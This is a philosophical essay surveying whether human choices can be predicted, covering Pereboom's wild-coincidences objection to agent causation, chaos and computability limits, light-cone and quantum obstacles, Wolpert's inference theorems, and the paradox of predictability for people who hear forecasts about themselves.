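
According to the *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Pereboom doubts that anyone causes her choices in this way, because he thinks agent causation cannot be reconciled with our best physical theories.

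Pereboom's argument starts from a large class of possible actions, each with some physical component, such as a pattern of firing in the brain, to which the laws of nature give a probability of 0.32. If there are 10,000 opportunities for such actions, we should expect people to perform about 3,200 of them, with roughly a 95% chance that the number will fall between 3,110 and 3,290. But if agent causation is true, each person could act against whatever inclines her on every occasion, so nothing keeps her choices in line with the odds. Pereboom says it would be a "wild coincidence" if the total still came out near 3,200 and the same happened for every other probability.

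A libertarian could answer that agents push their brains away from what the laws predict, so the overall frequencies of their choices do not match the predicted ones. This is at least testable, because a machine that gave accurate odds for everything else in nature would give inaccurate odds for free choices. Chisholm thought that the usual statistical laws stop applying to a person's neurons when she acts as an agent, and O'Connor has suggested that another kind of law, neither deterministic nor statistical, might apply at such times. Runyan, in *Agent-causal libertarianism, statistical neural laws and wild coincidences*, agrees with them about agent causation but finds both suggestions ad hoc and short of evidence.

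On Randolph Clarke's account, the totals can match the odds without any coincidence. He holds that a free decision has two causes working together, the person and her recognition of her reasons, and that by a law of nature her reasons produce the decision only if she does. The 0.32 chance that Leo's reasons will lead him to lie is then also the chance that Leo will cause himself to lie. Jordan Baker has defended this answer against Pereboom. On this account, Leo can still go either way each time, but he has no power to depart from the odds in the long run. The best possible machine could therefore give accurate odds for everything he does, which is enough to trouble Aaronson.

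Runyan's own reply is that the odds may not stay fixed. He imagines Ellie, who at the start of a course has a 32% chance of raising her hand at each opportunity. By a standard statistical test, any total from 25 to 39 in 100 opportunities would fit that figure. If she raises her hand three times running, her motivation may drop and make her less likely to do it again, just as eating makes us less likely to eat more. Her actions would then help keep her total within the expected range, without any coincidence. Pereboom needs to assume that the odds stay the same whatever she does, and Runyan says there is no evidence for this.

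Changing odds do not obviously solve the problem, though. A weather forecaster's figures change every day, but we can still check whether it rains on about 32% of the days to which she gave a 32% chance. Pereboom could similarly collect all the occasions when the odds were 0.32, whatever had changed them, and ask why free agents' choices match that figure.

Two other papers deny that the match needs an explanation. *Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences* (2023) argues that the objection succeeds if the laws are deterministic but fails if they are statistical. *A Response to the Problem of Wild Coincidences* (Taggart 2020) argues that the objection does not make agent causation unlikely, even if physical laws fix the long-run frequencies of all events. Clarke's explanation is probably the best one for anyone who still thinks the match needs explaining.

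### Could neuroscience refute libertarianism?

The philosopher Marcelo Fischborn thinks that in principle it could. He debated the question online with Nahmias and with Adina Roskies, who works in philosophy and neuroscience. Fischborn thinks a choice could be shown not to be free in the libertarian sense without showing that the whole universe is deterministic. Suppose scientists found that whenever a certain pattern of activity occurs in anyone's brain, that person decides to press a certain button, and that people have no control over whether the pattern occurs. Anyone who had the pattern would have been unable to choose otherwise. Chisholm would have to say that the choice was not free, and Kane that it was not self-forming. Fischborn calls claims like this "statements of local determination". He does not think the well-known experiments on brain activity before decisions have established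 any.

Nahmias and Roskies agreed with him about the experiments. Nahmias objected that a person's brain state a few seconds before a choice may be partly the person's own doing, as may much of what Monday's scan recorded, so the main arguments for incompatibilism do not apply to it. For example, a volunteer who has agreed to press buttons has helped cause whatever state leads her to press one. He also doubted that neuroscientists would find such laws for complex decisions, because the same decision may involve different patterns in different brains, and a complicated pattern may never occur twice.

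Roskies gave the example of a driver who sees a traffic light turn yellow and accelerates. Soon she is going too fast to stop, but she may still have freely decided to go on. Even if a decision cannot change after a certain point, the person may have been free before then. Roskies also argued that a group of neurons small enough to obey a strict law would be too small to make a decision, and that a network large enough to make one would be open to too many other influences to obey such a law.

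She also argued that, because Kane expects self-forming choices to be rare, finding that some choices are determined should hardly reduce anyone's confidence in his theory. Suppose the theory holds that one choice in 1,000 is self-forming, and you think it is as likely to be true as the view that every choice is determined, with a probability of 50% each. If scientists examined 100 choices at random and showed that every one was determined, your confidence in Kane's theory should fall only to about 47.5%. If they showed this for 3,000 choices, it should fall to about 5%.

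Fischborn accepted this and proposed the stronger hypothesis that for every choice there is some type of earlier brain event that always leads to it. If this were true, neither Chisholm's kind of freedom nor Kane's would exist. He admitted that the hypothesis now looks unlikely, but said we know this partly from neuroscience, so neuroscience does bear on the question. Roskies answered that learning why we can't get a kind of evidence is not the same as having evidence.

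Most of these doubts are about whether scientists could find general laws linking types of brain state to types of decision. Anna's machine would not need such laws, because it would use the physics of one brain and its surroundings to calculate each decision individually. It would not matter whether the same pattern ever occurred again.

### If the machine were never wrong

Suppose such a machine had forecast thousands of people's hardest decisions without a mistake. A believer in Kane's theory could say that the open choices had all happened to match the forecasts, but if each choice had an even chance of going either way, the probability of this would halve with every choice. A believer in agent causation could say that people had always freely chosen what the physics required. That would be the coincidence Pereboom describes, but with deterministic laws, and *Taming Pereboom's Wild Coincidences*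 accepts his argument in that case.

Van Inwagen wrote in 1983 that if he became convinced that determinism was true, he would give up incompatibilism and go on believing that people are free and responsible. He would reject beta, the rule used to argue that, under determinism, we have no choice about our actions because we have no choice about the past or the laws of nature. He thought beta was a truth of reason, but noted that science had refuted other principles that people had once accepted on the same basis.

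John Martin Fischer calls this "metaphysical flip-flopping" in *Libertarianism and the Problem of Flip-flopping* (2016). He cannot see what determinism has to do with beta. If van Inwagen would have a good reason to reject beta once physicists had established determinism, he should have that reason now and already be a compatibilist. If his only reason would be that beta led to an unwelcome conclusion, rejecting it would be bad reasoning. Fischer also does not see why the mistake would have to be in beta rather than in the belief that we are free. He recalls van Inwagen's remark about preferring libertarianism to compatibilism: "I must choose between the puzzling and the inconceivable. I choose the puzzling." Fischer asks how compatibilism can be inconceivable to someone who knows that he might come to believe it.

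The last point is a good one, but van Inwagen can answer some of the rest. I may trust both my watch and the station clock, and know that I would blame the watch if they disagreed. That gives me no reason to distrust the watch today. In the same way, van Inwagen can accept beta while nothing conflicts with it and still be more confident that people are responsible for what they do. But I can check a station clock against other clocks. Fischer's point is that no experiment could establish that we are responsible, so van Inwagen's confidence that we are has to rest on something else.

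More broadly, Fischer objects that libertarians make our freedom "hang on a thread". If physicists discovered that the laws of nature give every event a probability of 100%, not 99% as they had thought, a libertarian who still held that free will is incompatible with determinism would have to conclude that nobody had ever been responsible for anything. Fischer finds it hard to believe that our responsibility could depend on such a small difference.

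Some libertarians accept that their view depends partly on how the brain works. Mark Balaguer divides libertarianism into two claims. The first is that people make some decisions that are both undetermined and appropriately non-random, meaning roughly that the person still controls them, and that the lack of determination contributes to this control. The second is about what free will requires. Philosophers can argue about the second, but Balaguer regards the first as an open empirical question about what happens in our brains when we make torn decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that our present understanding of the brain gives little evidence either way. Someone who takes Balaguer's view has no reason to say in advance that Anna's machine is impossible, and should want to see how well it predicts hard choices.

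## Does determinism make human behaviour predictable?

Suppose that libertarians are wrong and determinism is true. The state of the world on Monday, together with the laws of nature, then settles which job Anna will take. A predictor outside the world could work out her choice in advance, given enough data and computing power. But Anna's machine has to collect its data and do its calculations inside the world it is forecasting, and it faces several obstacles that could make it fail. Better instruments would help with the weakest of these, but no instrument that physics allows could overcome the strongest.

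### Small errors that grow

Hoefer's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates chaos with a billiard table that has a rounded obstacle in the middle. If a ball is rolled twice in almost the same direction, the straight walls hardly widen the gap between the two paths, but each bounce off the obstacle multiplies it. After several bounces the paths have nothing in common. The table is deterministic, since exactly the same push always produces the same path, but nobody can know the push exactly, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict the path.

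Suppose any error in the machine's picture of Anna's brain grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every tenth of a second. Over ten seconds, the error grows by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, so the machine needs about 43 more decimal digits in its data to offset that growth. Each further digit extends the forecast by 0.23 seconds, and a forecast from Monday to Friday would need about 1.5 million of them.

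In Laplace's physics this is a practical obstacle, though a huge one. Every particle has an exact position, and no law limits how precisely an instrument can measure it. In the actual world, precision probably has a limit. If the machine starts with positions accurate to the width of an atom, it needs another 25 digits to reach the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists doubt that ordinary distances still make sense. At the assumed rate of growth, that precision is enough for a forecast of about six seconds, though quantum mechanics would make the forecast fail long before then.

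The rate is invented, and neuroscientists have only partial evidence about the real one. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues simulated a small piece of rat cortex in great biological detail. Simulations that began in the same state rapidly diverged, largely because cells release their chemical signals partly at random. An earlier paper by the same group, *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability* (2018), found that even without other noise, nudges too weak to make a cell fire were enough to cause divergence. But weak signals from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses, could briefly overcome the chaos and make the cells fire at reliable times.

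Evidence from living brains is mixed. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* describes an experiment on awake mice in which a few extra spikes in a single neuron set off responses across the surrounding cortex. The responses carried information about where the disturbance had started, so it had spread without becoming scrambled. *Whole Brain Network Dynamics of Epileptic Seizures at Single Cell Resolution* (2022) estimates from recordings that small differences neither grow nor shrink much in normal activity, and that they grow faster during generalised seizures. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* describes one view, that much of the apparent noise in the cortex comes from things experimenters have not measured or controlled, such as tiny eye movements.

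The precision a forecast needs depends heavily on how fast errors grow. If errors grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) only every ten seconds, a ten-second forecast would need less than one extra digit of precision in the initial measurements, and a forecast four days ahead would need about 15,000.

Even a chaotic brain might make predictable choices. The timing of every neural spike in Anna's week could change and she could still go to the hospital, if her reasons for going were strong enough. Chaos should matter most when she is torn between options, which is also when Kane expects free choices to occur.

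### Calculations that no computer can finish

Even a machine with perfect data would have to calculate what follows from them. In *Determinism, Laws, and Predictability in Principle* (1972), the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that determinism does not guarantee that this calculation is possible, because the laws of nature might have consequences that no algorithm can compute.

A deterministic world can be impossible for any algorithm to predict. Such a world could contain only a lamp and a counter that goes up by one every second. When the counter reads n, the lamp is lit if the nth possible computer program would eventually stop, and dark otherwise. This world is deterministic because its law and the counter's present reading settle whether the lamp will be lit at any later second. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually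 stop, so no algorithm can forecast the lamp at every later second.

This would be an obstacle in principle if our laws resembled the lamp's, but as far as physicists know, they do not. Lloyd, a physicist who works on quantum computing, points out in *A Turing test for free will* (2013) that a computer can simulate the known laws, given a source of random numbers for quantum events. But he thinks a related limit applies to decisions, even when the laws are simple and deterministic. No general method can determine whether a decider will ever reach a decision, because such a method would solve Turing's problem.

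Anna has a deadline, so what matters for her is how long the calculation takes. Lloyd adapts a proof by the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. He treats a decider that has not answered in time as having answered "no", and numbers all the possible deciders with the same time limit and all the yes-or-no questions they might face. Suppose someone has a general method for working out any decider's answer within that limit. We can then build a contrary decider that, when it faces question k, uses the method to find decider k's answer to question k and gives the opposite answer. The contrary decider works within the limit, so it has a number of its own, say 5,000. Its answer to question 5,000 must then be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. So any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide.

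Lloyd concludes that Anna cannot expect to learn her decision faster than by making it, because it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". He thinks this is why people feel free whether or not determinism is true. Compatibilists can take this as justifying part of what we mean by free will, and incompatibilists can take it as explaining why we have the illusion of free will. Lloyd also offers a four-question test for whether something is likely to believe that it has free will. He argues that a phone's operating system comes close to meeting the criteria, though he denies that this would make it conscious.

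The theorem shows only that general methods of prediction are sometimes too slow. A quick method may still work for a particular person. Lloyd reports that for years he would study the menu at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

Aaronson objects that such results do not rule out prediction by someone else. To predict Bob, Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob has. In computer science, a program that takes n²·⁰⁰⁰¹ steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. So Lloyd has found an obstacle in principle to predicting yourself, but an outside predictor faces only the practical problem of getting a faster computer.

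The philosopher Jenann Ismael thinks Lloyd has also misdescribed self-prediction. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), she argues that speed is irrelevant. Even if Anna had a fast and perfect simulation of her own decision, she could look at the result and do something else, and solving Turing's problem would not change that. Ismael thinks this ability to defy any forecast we hear explains our feeling of freedom better than the limits of computers do.

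### Facts that have not arrived

Ismael argues that a predictor inside the world could never have the data it would need, however well it could calculate.

Take Newton's physics first. Suppose the machine has listed every particle it can find, with its position and speed. Does the list settle what Anna does on Friday? It does not, because the laws also allow a world that contains everything on the list and one more thing, such as a distant body whose pull changes what happens. The prediction follows only if we add that the list is complete. No observation can establish this, since a predictor could go on collecting facts for ever without learning that there were no more to collect. (Hoefer describes an extreme case, which he calls a "space invader". Newton's laws set no limit on speed, so they permit an object to arrive from infinitely far away in a finite time. Nothing in the earlier state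 of the world would give a sign of it, so Laplace's own physics is not strictly deterministic.)

Relativity makes the problem more precise by limiting speed. Only what lies in an event's past light cone can affect it. The cone consists of all the places and times from which something travelling no faster than light could have reached the event. It widens by a light-day in every direction for each day we go back, so on Monday the starlight that Anna saw on Thursday was three light-days away, at the edge of the cone of that sighting.

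When the machine prints its card on Monday, it can have information only from Monday's past light cone. The facts that fix Anna's choice on Friday fill Friday's past light cone, which is larger. A thousand years ago, Monday's cone had a radius of a thousand light-years, and Friday's radius was four light-days longer. However far back we go, there is a shell four light-days thick that can affect Anna by Friday, but no information from it can have reached the machine by Monday. Probes would not help, since their reports cannot travel faster than light. Information from the shell arrives gradually during the week, and the last of it arrives at the moment she chooses.

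Ismael uses this to separate three theses that people often run together:

- **Local microdeterminism:** the initial state of any open system, together with whatever reaches it from outside, fixes how it develops.
- **Causal determinism:** earlier events necessitate every event.
- **Laplacean determinism:** the state of the whole universe across a complete slice of space fixes its whole future.

Local microdeterminism implies Laplacean determinism, and both hold in the standard examples of deterministic physical theories. Neither implies causal determinism, which Ismael argues fails in those same theories because no set of events in Monday's past necessitates what happens on Friday. In debates about free will, "determinism" usually means Laplacean determinism, which is of no use to a predictor inside the world.

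This obstacle exists even in principle, but it rules out only certain prediction. Nearly everything that will influence Anna this week is already on Earth on Monday, and most of what arrives from the shell is faint light. A machine could predict her behaviour on the assumption that nothing unusual was on its way, and that assumption would hardly ever make the prediction wrong, unless her brain were so sensitive that faint light could change her decision.

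Ismael also draws a bolder conclusion from relativity. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about whether an event in the shell happens before or after the machine prints its card, and none of them is mistaken. So she denies that the facts in the shell are already there on Monday. She calls knowledge of the total state "information from the future", and says that distant events share some of the openness of the future.

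I doubt this helps Anna much. On Ismael's own account, an event is open if it is sensitive to what we do. Anna's actions cannot affect anything in the shell, because a signal from her would also have to travel faster than light. When the shell's contents reach her, they will belong to her past. A defender of the consequence argument can say that nobody ever has a choice about them, whether or not they have "already" happened.

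### A question the machine must get wrong

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert found a limit on prediction that would apply even to a machine that had complete data and could calculate anything. He set it out in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and gave a simpler version in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

Wolpert defines an inference device as anything that we can set up in various ways and that then gives a yes-or-no answer. In every history of the universe that the laws of nature allow, the device has some set-up and gives some answer. The device infers whether the sky over Greenwich will be cloudy at noon if one set-up guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?", whatever else is true of the history.

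The device cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer is not "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer is "no". With 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", a correct answer Y would have to satisfy Y = −Y, which neither number does. This is true however the device is set up, so for every device there is at least one thing it cannot infer.

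The question can also be about the physical world. Suppose that determinism is true and the device must answer at eleven. Take every possible history in which it answers "yes", and collect the states that the universe is in at noon in those histories. We ask the device at ten whether the universe will be in a state outside this collection at noon. Although this question is about where all the particles will be, either answer the device gives will again be false.

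The proof does not rely on any assumptions about chaos, the speed of light or quantum mechanics, and it holds for a universe with finitely many states and for a device more powerful than any computer. Adding a second device to answer the questions that the first gets wrong does not help, because the two count as a single device, which also gets a question wrong.

This is a limit in principle on any predictor inside the world, but a narrow one. The theorem holds even if the device answers after noon, when the particles are already in place, so the difficulty is not really about foresight. It arises because the question is partly about the device's own answer. In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, Aaronson said that this limit had always seemed "pretty obvious" to him and that he doubted Laplace would disagree. Laplace's intelligence does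 seem to be outside the world, so its answers would not be among the facts.

A second theorem of Wolpert's matters more for Anna. Two devices that we can set up independently cannot both infer each other's answers. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice is thinking "yes", and Alice has to say whether Bob is not thinking "yes". If Alice thinks "yes", a correct Bob thinks "yes" too, so Alice is wrong. If she thinks "no", a correct Bob thinks "no", and she is wrong again. But one device may be able to infer all the others, so the theorem allows a machine that correctly forecasts everything Anna does, as long as she is not forecasting the machine.

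### Quantum states that nobody can copy

Quantum mechanics is the most serious obstacle to predicting human behaviour with a real machine. Aaronson considers it settled that the world is not deterministic. Experiments on pairs of particles, based on work that John Bell began in the 1960s, show that nothing fixes the results of certain measurements in advance, unless the particles influence each other faster than light or some contrived correlation links them to the experimenters' choices. Hoefer is less sure, because some versions of quantum mechanics are deterministic.

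David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, published in 1952, is the clearest example of a theory in which everything is fixed but nobody can predict it. Every particle always has an exact position, and an equation determines how it moves. If the initial positions have a certain statistical spread, the theory gives the same observable results as standard quantum mechanics, so it too gives only the odds of when an atom will decay. Aaronson describes it as pushing all the randomness back to the beginning of time. The theory does not yet cover everything in modern particle physics, but it shows that a world can be deterministic without being predictable to anyone inside it.

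Even so, a predictor may need only odds. Accurate odds on Anna's choices would trouble Aaronson as much as forecasts made with certainty, since a radioactive atom is not free just because we can give only the odds that it will decay.

Aaronson therefore looks for a stronger kind of unpredictability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. Nearly everyone would put the odds that the last digit of the Dow Jones share index will be even three weeks from today at about 50%. But reasonable people have no agreed way to give odds that we will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation in the next 500 years. In Aaronson's sense, a system is free only if its behaviour is uncertain in the second way even to the best predictor that physics allows. He offers this as a necessary condition of free will, not a definition.

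A good enough scanner could read any ordinary fact about a brain, such as the strength of a connection between two cells, but no machine can copy an arbitrary quantum state. The simplest quantum state, that of a quantum bit or qubit, has the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β determine the odds of finding 0 or 1. A copying machine would have to turn this qubit into two qubits in the same state, and the description of the pair contains the terms α², αβ and β². Quantum mechanics allows only changes that are linear in α and β, so such a machine is impossible, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. Measuring the qubit doesn't reveal its full state either, because a measurement yields a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

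Aaronson proposes that some qubits, which he calls freebits, have reached us from the beginning of the universe without leaving a readable trace. Physicists have no agreed probabilities for the initial state of the universe, so nobody could assign probabilities to freebits either. Qubits from a laser would not count, because a predictor could examine the laser. In a brain, a photon carrying a freebit might disturb a few molecules near a channel in a nerve cell's membrane. The channel might then open and the cell might fire, which might trigger other cells until the person did something different.

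He presents this as a possibility that experiments could refute, and says that he is sceptical of it himself. There are several objections:

- **The source.** Light left over from the early universe reaches us all the time, but it set out about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and something in the hot early universe may have left a record of its state. A person deep in a mine would also receive none of it, and would presumably not lose her freedom there.
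- **The weather.** If tiny disturbances make people free, the weather should be free as well. Aaronson answers that a butterfly may change whether there is a storm in Shanghai next year but will hardly change the odds of one, since countless other disturbances are already part of the calculation. In a brain, one cell on the edge of firing might change the odds themselves.
- **The past.** If Anna's choice is free and also depends on a qubit from the Big Bang, then her choice seems to help settle what that qubit was. Aaronson accepts this. The basic equations of physics work equally well in both directions of time, and he allows a choice to settle only microscopic facts that nobody could have recorded without disturbing them.
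- **The gerbil.** A computer program converses as well as a person does, and breaks ties by consulting the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If the gerbil's movements have no reliable odds, the program meets Aaronson's condition, and if someone unplugs the box it no longer does. It is hard to believe that the gerbil was giving the program freedom.

Aaronson thinks the gerbil is the most serious objection. He replies that we could swap the gerbil for another source of noise without changing the program, whereas a brain's noise may be impossible to separate from its thinking. That might well explain why nobody could copy Anna, but it does not explain how the noise would give her more control over which job she takes.

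In *The Free Will Function*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2012) requires that a free choice should not follow from any information available beforehand, and also that it should not be a matter of chance. Suppose that each time Anna makes a decision she has ten options, numbered 0 to 9. Her choices follow the digits of a number that, like π, has endless digits after the decimal point, but in reverse order, starting from a digit very far along. An observer who has recorded all her past choices knows only a run of late digits, and the next choice depends on an earlier one. Nobody could predict it from the past, but it is not random either, because the number has exactly one digit in that place. Hossenfelder calls such choices determined but not deterministic, and suggests that in some sense the person is the function that generates her choices.

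She intends the example only to show that the idea is consistent. But she treats the function as a fundamental law, and if it is one, the state of the world and the laws fix what Anna will do, so Anna's world is deterministic. If it is not a law, we still need to know what makes the digits Anna's own. An incompatibilist will say that nobody has a choice about the digits of a number.

### Whether any of this matters to freedom

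Most compatibilists and sceptics think that the question of free will does not depend on whether human behaviour can be predicted. For a compatibilist, Anna is in control because she responds to her reasons, and she would respond to them in the same way whether the machine predicted her correctly or failed because its data were a few digits short. Being hard to predict does not in itself give her control, since a lava lamp is hard to predict too. Sceptics can rely on the consequence argument, which does not involve a predictor, so they can give up step 2 of the argument from prediction and lose only a vivid way of making their point.

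Hossenfelder reports that at the end of a physics conference in 2011, 17 of 40 respondents said that a perfect predictor of their choices was possible, and 18 of 38 said that one would undermine free will. Aaronson would rather ask how well anyone could ever predict a person than whether everything is determined, because physics and neuroscience can make progress on prediction. For example, he wants to know how long a microscopic change takes to alter what a brain does, and whether the change leaves other traces that a predictor could read instead.

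Ismael thinks determinism frightens people because it seems to mean that their power to defy a forecast is an illusion. She argues that this power is real even in a deterministic world.

Aaronson finds little comfort in the power to defy a forecast one has heard, since Alice can seal her forecast in an envelope and let Bob open it after he has acted. If her forecasts were reliably right, Aaronson thinks, reading them afterwards would probably change Bob's view of himself as much as hearing them in advance. Anna's card, which stays in a drawer until Saturday, works the same way, and neither Turing's theorem nor Wolpert's prevents it from being right.

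## Can a prediction be correct once the person has heard it?

Suppose that on Thursday Anna opens the drawer and reads the card, which predicts that she will accept the hospital's offer. She dislikes being told what she is going to do, so on Friday she accepts the post abroad instead, and the prediction is wrong. If the card had named the post abroad, she would have accepted the hospital's offer, and the prediction would still have been wrong. But if determinism is true, her choice was already settled on Monday. Philosophers call this apparent conflict the paradox of predictability.

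### The box with two lights

Ismael presents the paradox with a counterpredictive box, which does the opposite of whatever prediction it receives. The box has a red light and a green light. If someone tells it that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Anyone who can wire a switch could build one, and it would work in a deterministic world. Suppose that a machine with complete knowledge of the past has to tell the box which light it will flash. The machine ought to be right, because the past settles what the box will do, but the box's wiring guarantees that the prediction will be wrong.

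People who hear a prediction of what they will do can respond by doing the opposite. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, imagines someone who claims to know all the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe, and who tells you about a voluntary action you are going to perform. She expects most people to think that they could make it their policy to do the opposite, and that nothing would keep them from carrying it out.

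In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) imagine a predicting machine that has infinitely precise data about the past, can do any calculation, and always finishes in time. They concede that no physical machine could have these powers. They assume them because they want to find a single event that no machine in the world could predict, however good it was. The usual arguments against prediction start with a machine of limited powers and describe an event that it can't predict.

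In their example, a person will vote in a referendum. The machine starts work at time t₀ and must print its prediction at a later time t₁, before the person votes at t₂. A yes vote is 1 and a no vote is 0. P is the number the machine prints, and A is the person's action.

1. The machine's task is to make P = A.
2. The person sees P before voting.
3. The person is counterpredictive, so if she sees P, then A = not-P.
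4. To succeed, the machine must therefore make P = not-P, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation.

More knowledge would not prevent this kind of failure, although the philosopher Alvin Goldman had blamed it on a gap in the machine's knowledge. Suppose the machine prints 0 whenever it cannot find a correct answer. The person will then vote yes, and everyone, including the machine, can know this in advance. But if it printed 1 instead, she would vote no. Similarly, Anna's machine could print a second card saying that Anna will read the first card, which names the hospital, and go abroad. The second card would be correct as long as she never saw it.

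### Why a predictor outside the world escapes

Rummens and Cuypers compare the machine with an external predictor, which makes its own forecast, P*. U is the state of the whole world at t₀. If determinism is true, U and the laws of nature fix both the number the machine prints, P, and the person's vote, A, so there are functions g and h such that P = g(U) and A = h(U).

| External predictor | Embedded predictor |
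|---|---|
| P = g(U) | P = g(U) |
| A = h(U) | A = h(U) |
| P* = A | P = A |

The left-hand column has three equations and three unknowns. The first two equations give P and A, and the third sets P* equal to A. If the machine prints 0 by default, then P = 0, A = 1 and P* = 1, so the external predictor is right even though the machine is wrong. This is possible because P* is not an event in the world, so the person cannot react to it.

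The right-hand column has three equations but only two unknowns. The first two equations fix P and A, and the third requires them to be equal. Sometimes they will be, but determinism guarantees only that each has a definite value.

The person cannot outwit the external predictor by calculating the predicted action, P*, herself and doing the opposite. P* is whatever she actually does, so she would have to do something other than what she does, which is impossible.

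Even an astronomer's calculations have some effect on Jupiter, because gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range. Rummens and Cuypers argue that the astronomer can still make predictions because this effect is far too small to matter. A forecast for Anna that stays in a drawer also has too little effect to matter, but one that she reads has a large effect on what it forecasts.

### Forecasts that remain correct after publication

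If a person's action A depends on the prediction P she hears, then A = f(P), where f describes how she responds. The prediction is correct only if P = f(P). Mathematicians call a solution of this equation a fixed point because f leaves it unchanged.

Suppose Anna reads a card predicting whether she will take a hospital job or go abroad. She can respond in only four ways: take the job regardless of the prediction, go abroad regardless, always do what is predicted, or always do the opposite. A correct prediction is possible in the first three cases, and if she always does what is predicted, either prediction would be correct. If she always does the opposite, neither prediction can be correct.

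Counting the possible response rules does not support Rummens and Cuypers's view that solvable cases are exceptional. With n options, the share of rules with no fixed point, meaning no prediction that would come true once heard, is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is 25% for two options and rises towards about 37% as n grows. The count is little guide to how people really respond, because many of the rules are ones that nobody would follow, and in two of Anna's four rules the card makes no difference. But it does show that hearing a prediction need not make it false.

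Forecasts of what a whole population will do are often easier to get right, because the answer can take many values. Suppose people are less likely to vote when a pollster forecasts a high turnout, because they think their own votes matter less. If p is the published forecast and T is the actual turnout, let T = 0.7 − 0.4p. If the pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, turnout will be only 46%. But she can find a correct forecast by solving p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which gives p = 0.5, so if she publishes 50%, turnout will be 50%.

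She could also find this figure by trial and error. If she forecasts 60% for the first election and then always forecasts the previous turnout, the turnouts are 46%, 51.6%, 49.4% and 50.3%. Each error is 40% of the one before, in the opposite direction. If one extra point in the forecast lowered turnout by more than a point, the errors would grow, but a correct forecast might still exist.

In 1954, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events*, made a general argument against the claim that social scientists cannot make correct public predictions because people react to them. Both papers used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. For a single forecast, the theorem can be shown on a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0% to 100%. A forecast is correct wherever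 the line on the graph meets the diagonal on which forecast and outcome are equal. The line cannot be below the diagonal at a forecast of 0% or above it at 100%, so if it is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

The number of voters is a whole number, so a real graph has small gaps. In a town with 101 voters, for example, turnout cannot be exactly 50%. Small gaps hardly matter if the pollster says "about 50%", but a large gap does. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, pointed out that voters may change their minds when a forecast switches from one winner to the other. Suppose 55% of voters support a candidate, but some of them want her to get a respectable result without winning. If a forecast puts her above 50%, they vote for her opponent and she gets 45%. If it puts her at 50% or below, they stay with her and she gets 55%, so no published figure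 can be correct. If fewer people defected and she still got 52%, a forecast of 52% would be correct.

Scriven also noticed that Simon's pollster relies on knowing two things the voters do not, namely how people would vote without a forecast and how they respond to one. A single contrarian rich enough to pay for the same research could make an exact forecast wrong.

Later economists disagreed about how often a correct public forecast exists. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one exists in most cases where public predictions are self-defeating. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of trade under uncertainty and found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

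The contrarian is the extreme case of Scriven's jump. Her graph has only two points, one above the diagonal and one below, and no line joins them. The machine could instead announce a probability p that she will take the hospital job. Suppose she responds by using a random device to take it with probability 1 − p. Scriven thought a contrarian could defeat statistical forecasts this way, but his rule has a fixed point at 50%, where the announcement would be correct. To defeat every forecast, she needs a rule that jumps, such as going abroad if the announced probability is 50% or more and taking the hospital job if it is less.

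Goldman went much further in 1968, and asked whether someone could read a complete and correct account of their own life. Rummens and Cuypers report his suggestion that some possible deterministic worlds contain such a "book of life", which its subject reads without making any of it false. They do not deny this, but think such a book would be a rare coincidence, because it would have to remain correct at every point where reading it affected what the person did. Suppose Anna's book contained 100 entries that could affect what she did, each with an independent 90% chance of having a version that would still come true after she read it. The chance that all 100 did would be about one in 38,000. If she would defy every version of even one entry, no correct book could include that entry for her to read in advance.

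### Scriven's agent, who works out the prediction herself

The machine might avoid all this by not revealing its prediction. Scriven argued that this would not always be enough, because a person may discover a prediction without being told it. In one of his examples, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully, and proves the agent wrong.

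In Scriven's strongest case, the person works out the prediction herself. Suppose Anna wants above all to make the machine wrong. She knows everything the machine knows about her and has enough computing power to work out what this implies about her choice before she makes it. If the information implies that she will take the hospital job, she will discover this and go abroad. So the information must either contain a mistake or imply nothing about her choice. Scriven concluded that determinism does not imply that everything is predictable in principle, though he thought her choice could still be explained exactly afterwards.

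She could also try to foil the machine by tossing a coin, but it would still be right half the time. If she chose at random among n options, it would be right one time in n, so the advantage of working out the prediction over choosing at random shrinks as the number of options grows. She also cannot defy every predictor if their forecasts cover all her options. If she must choose between the hospital and the post abroad, and one machine predicts each, one of them will be right.

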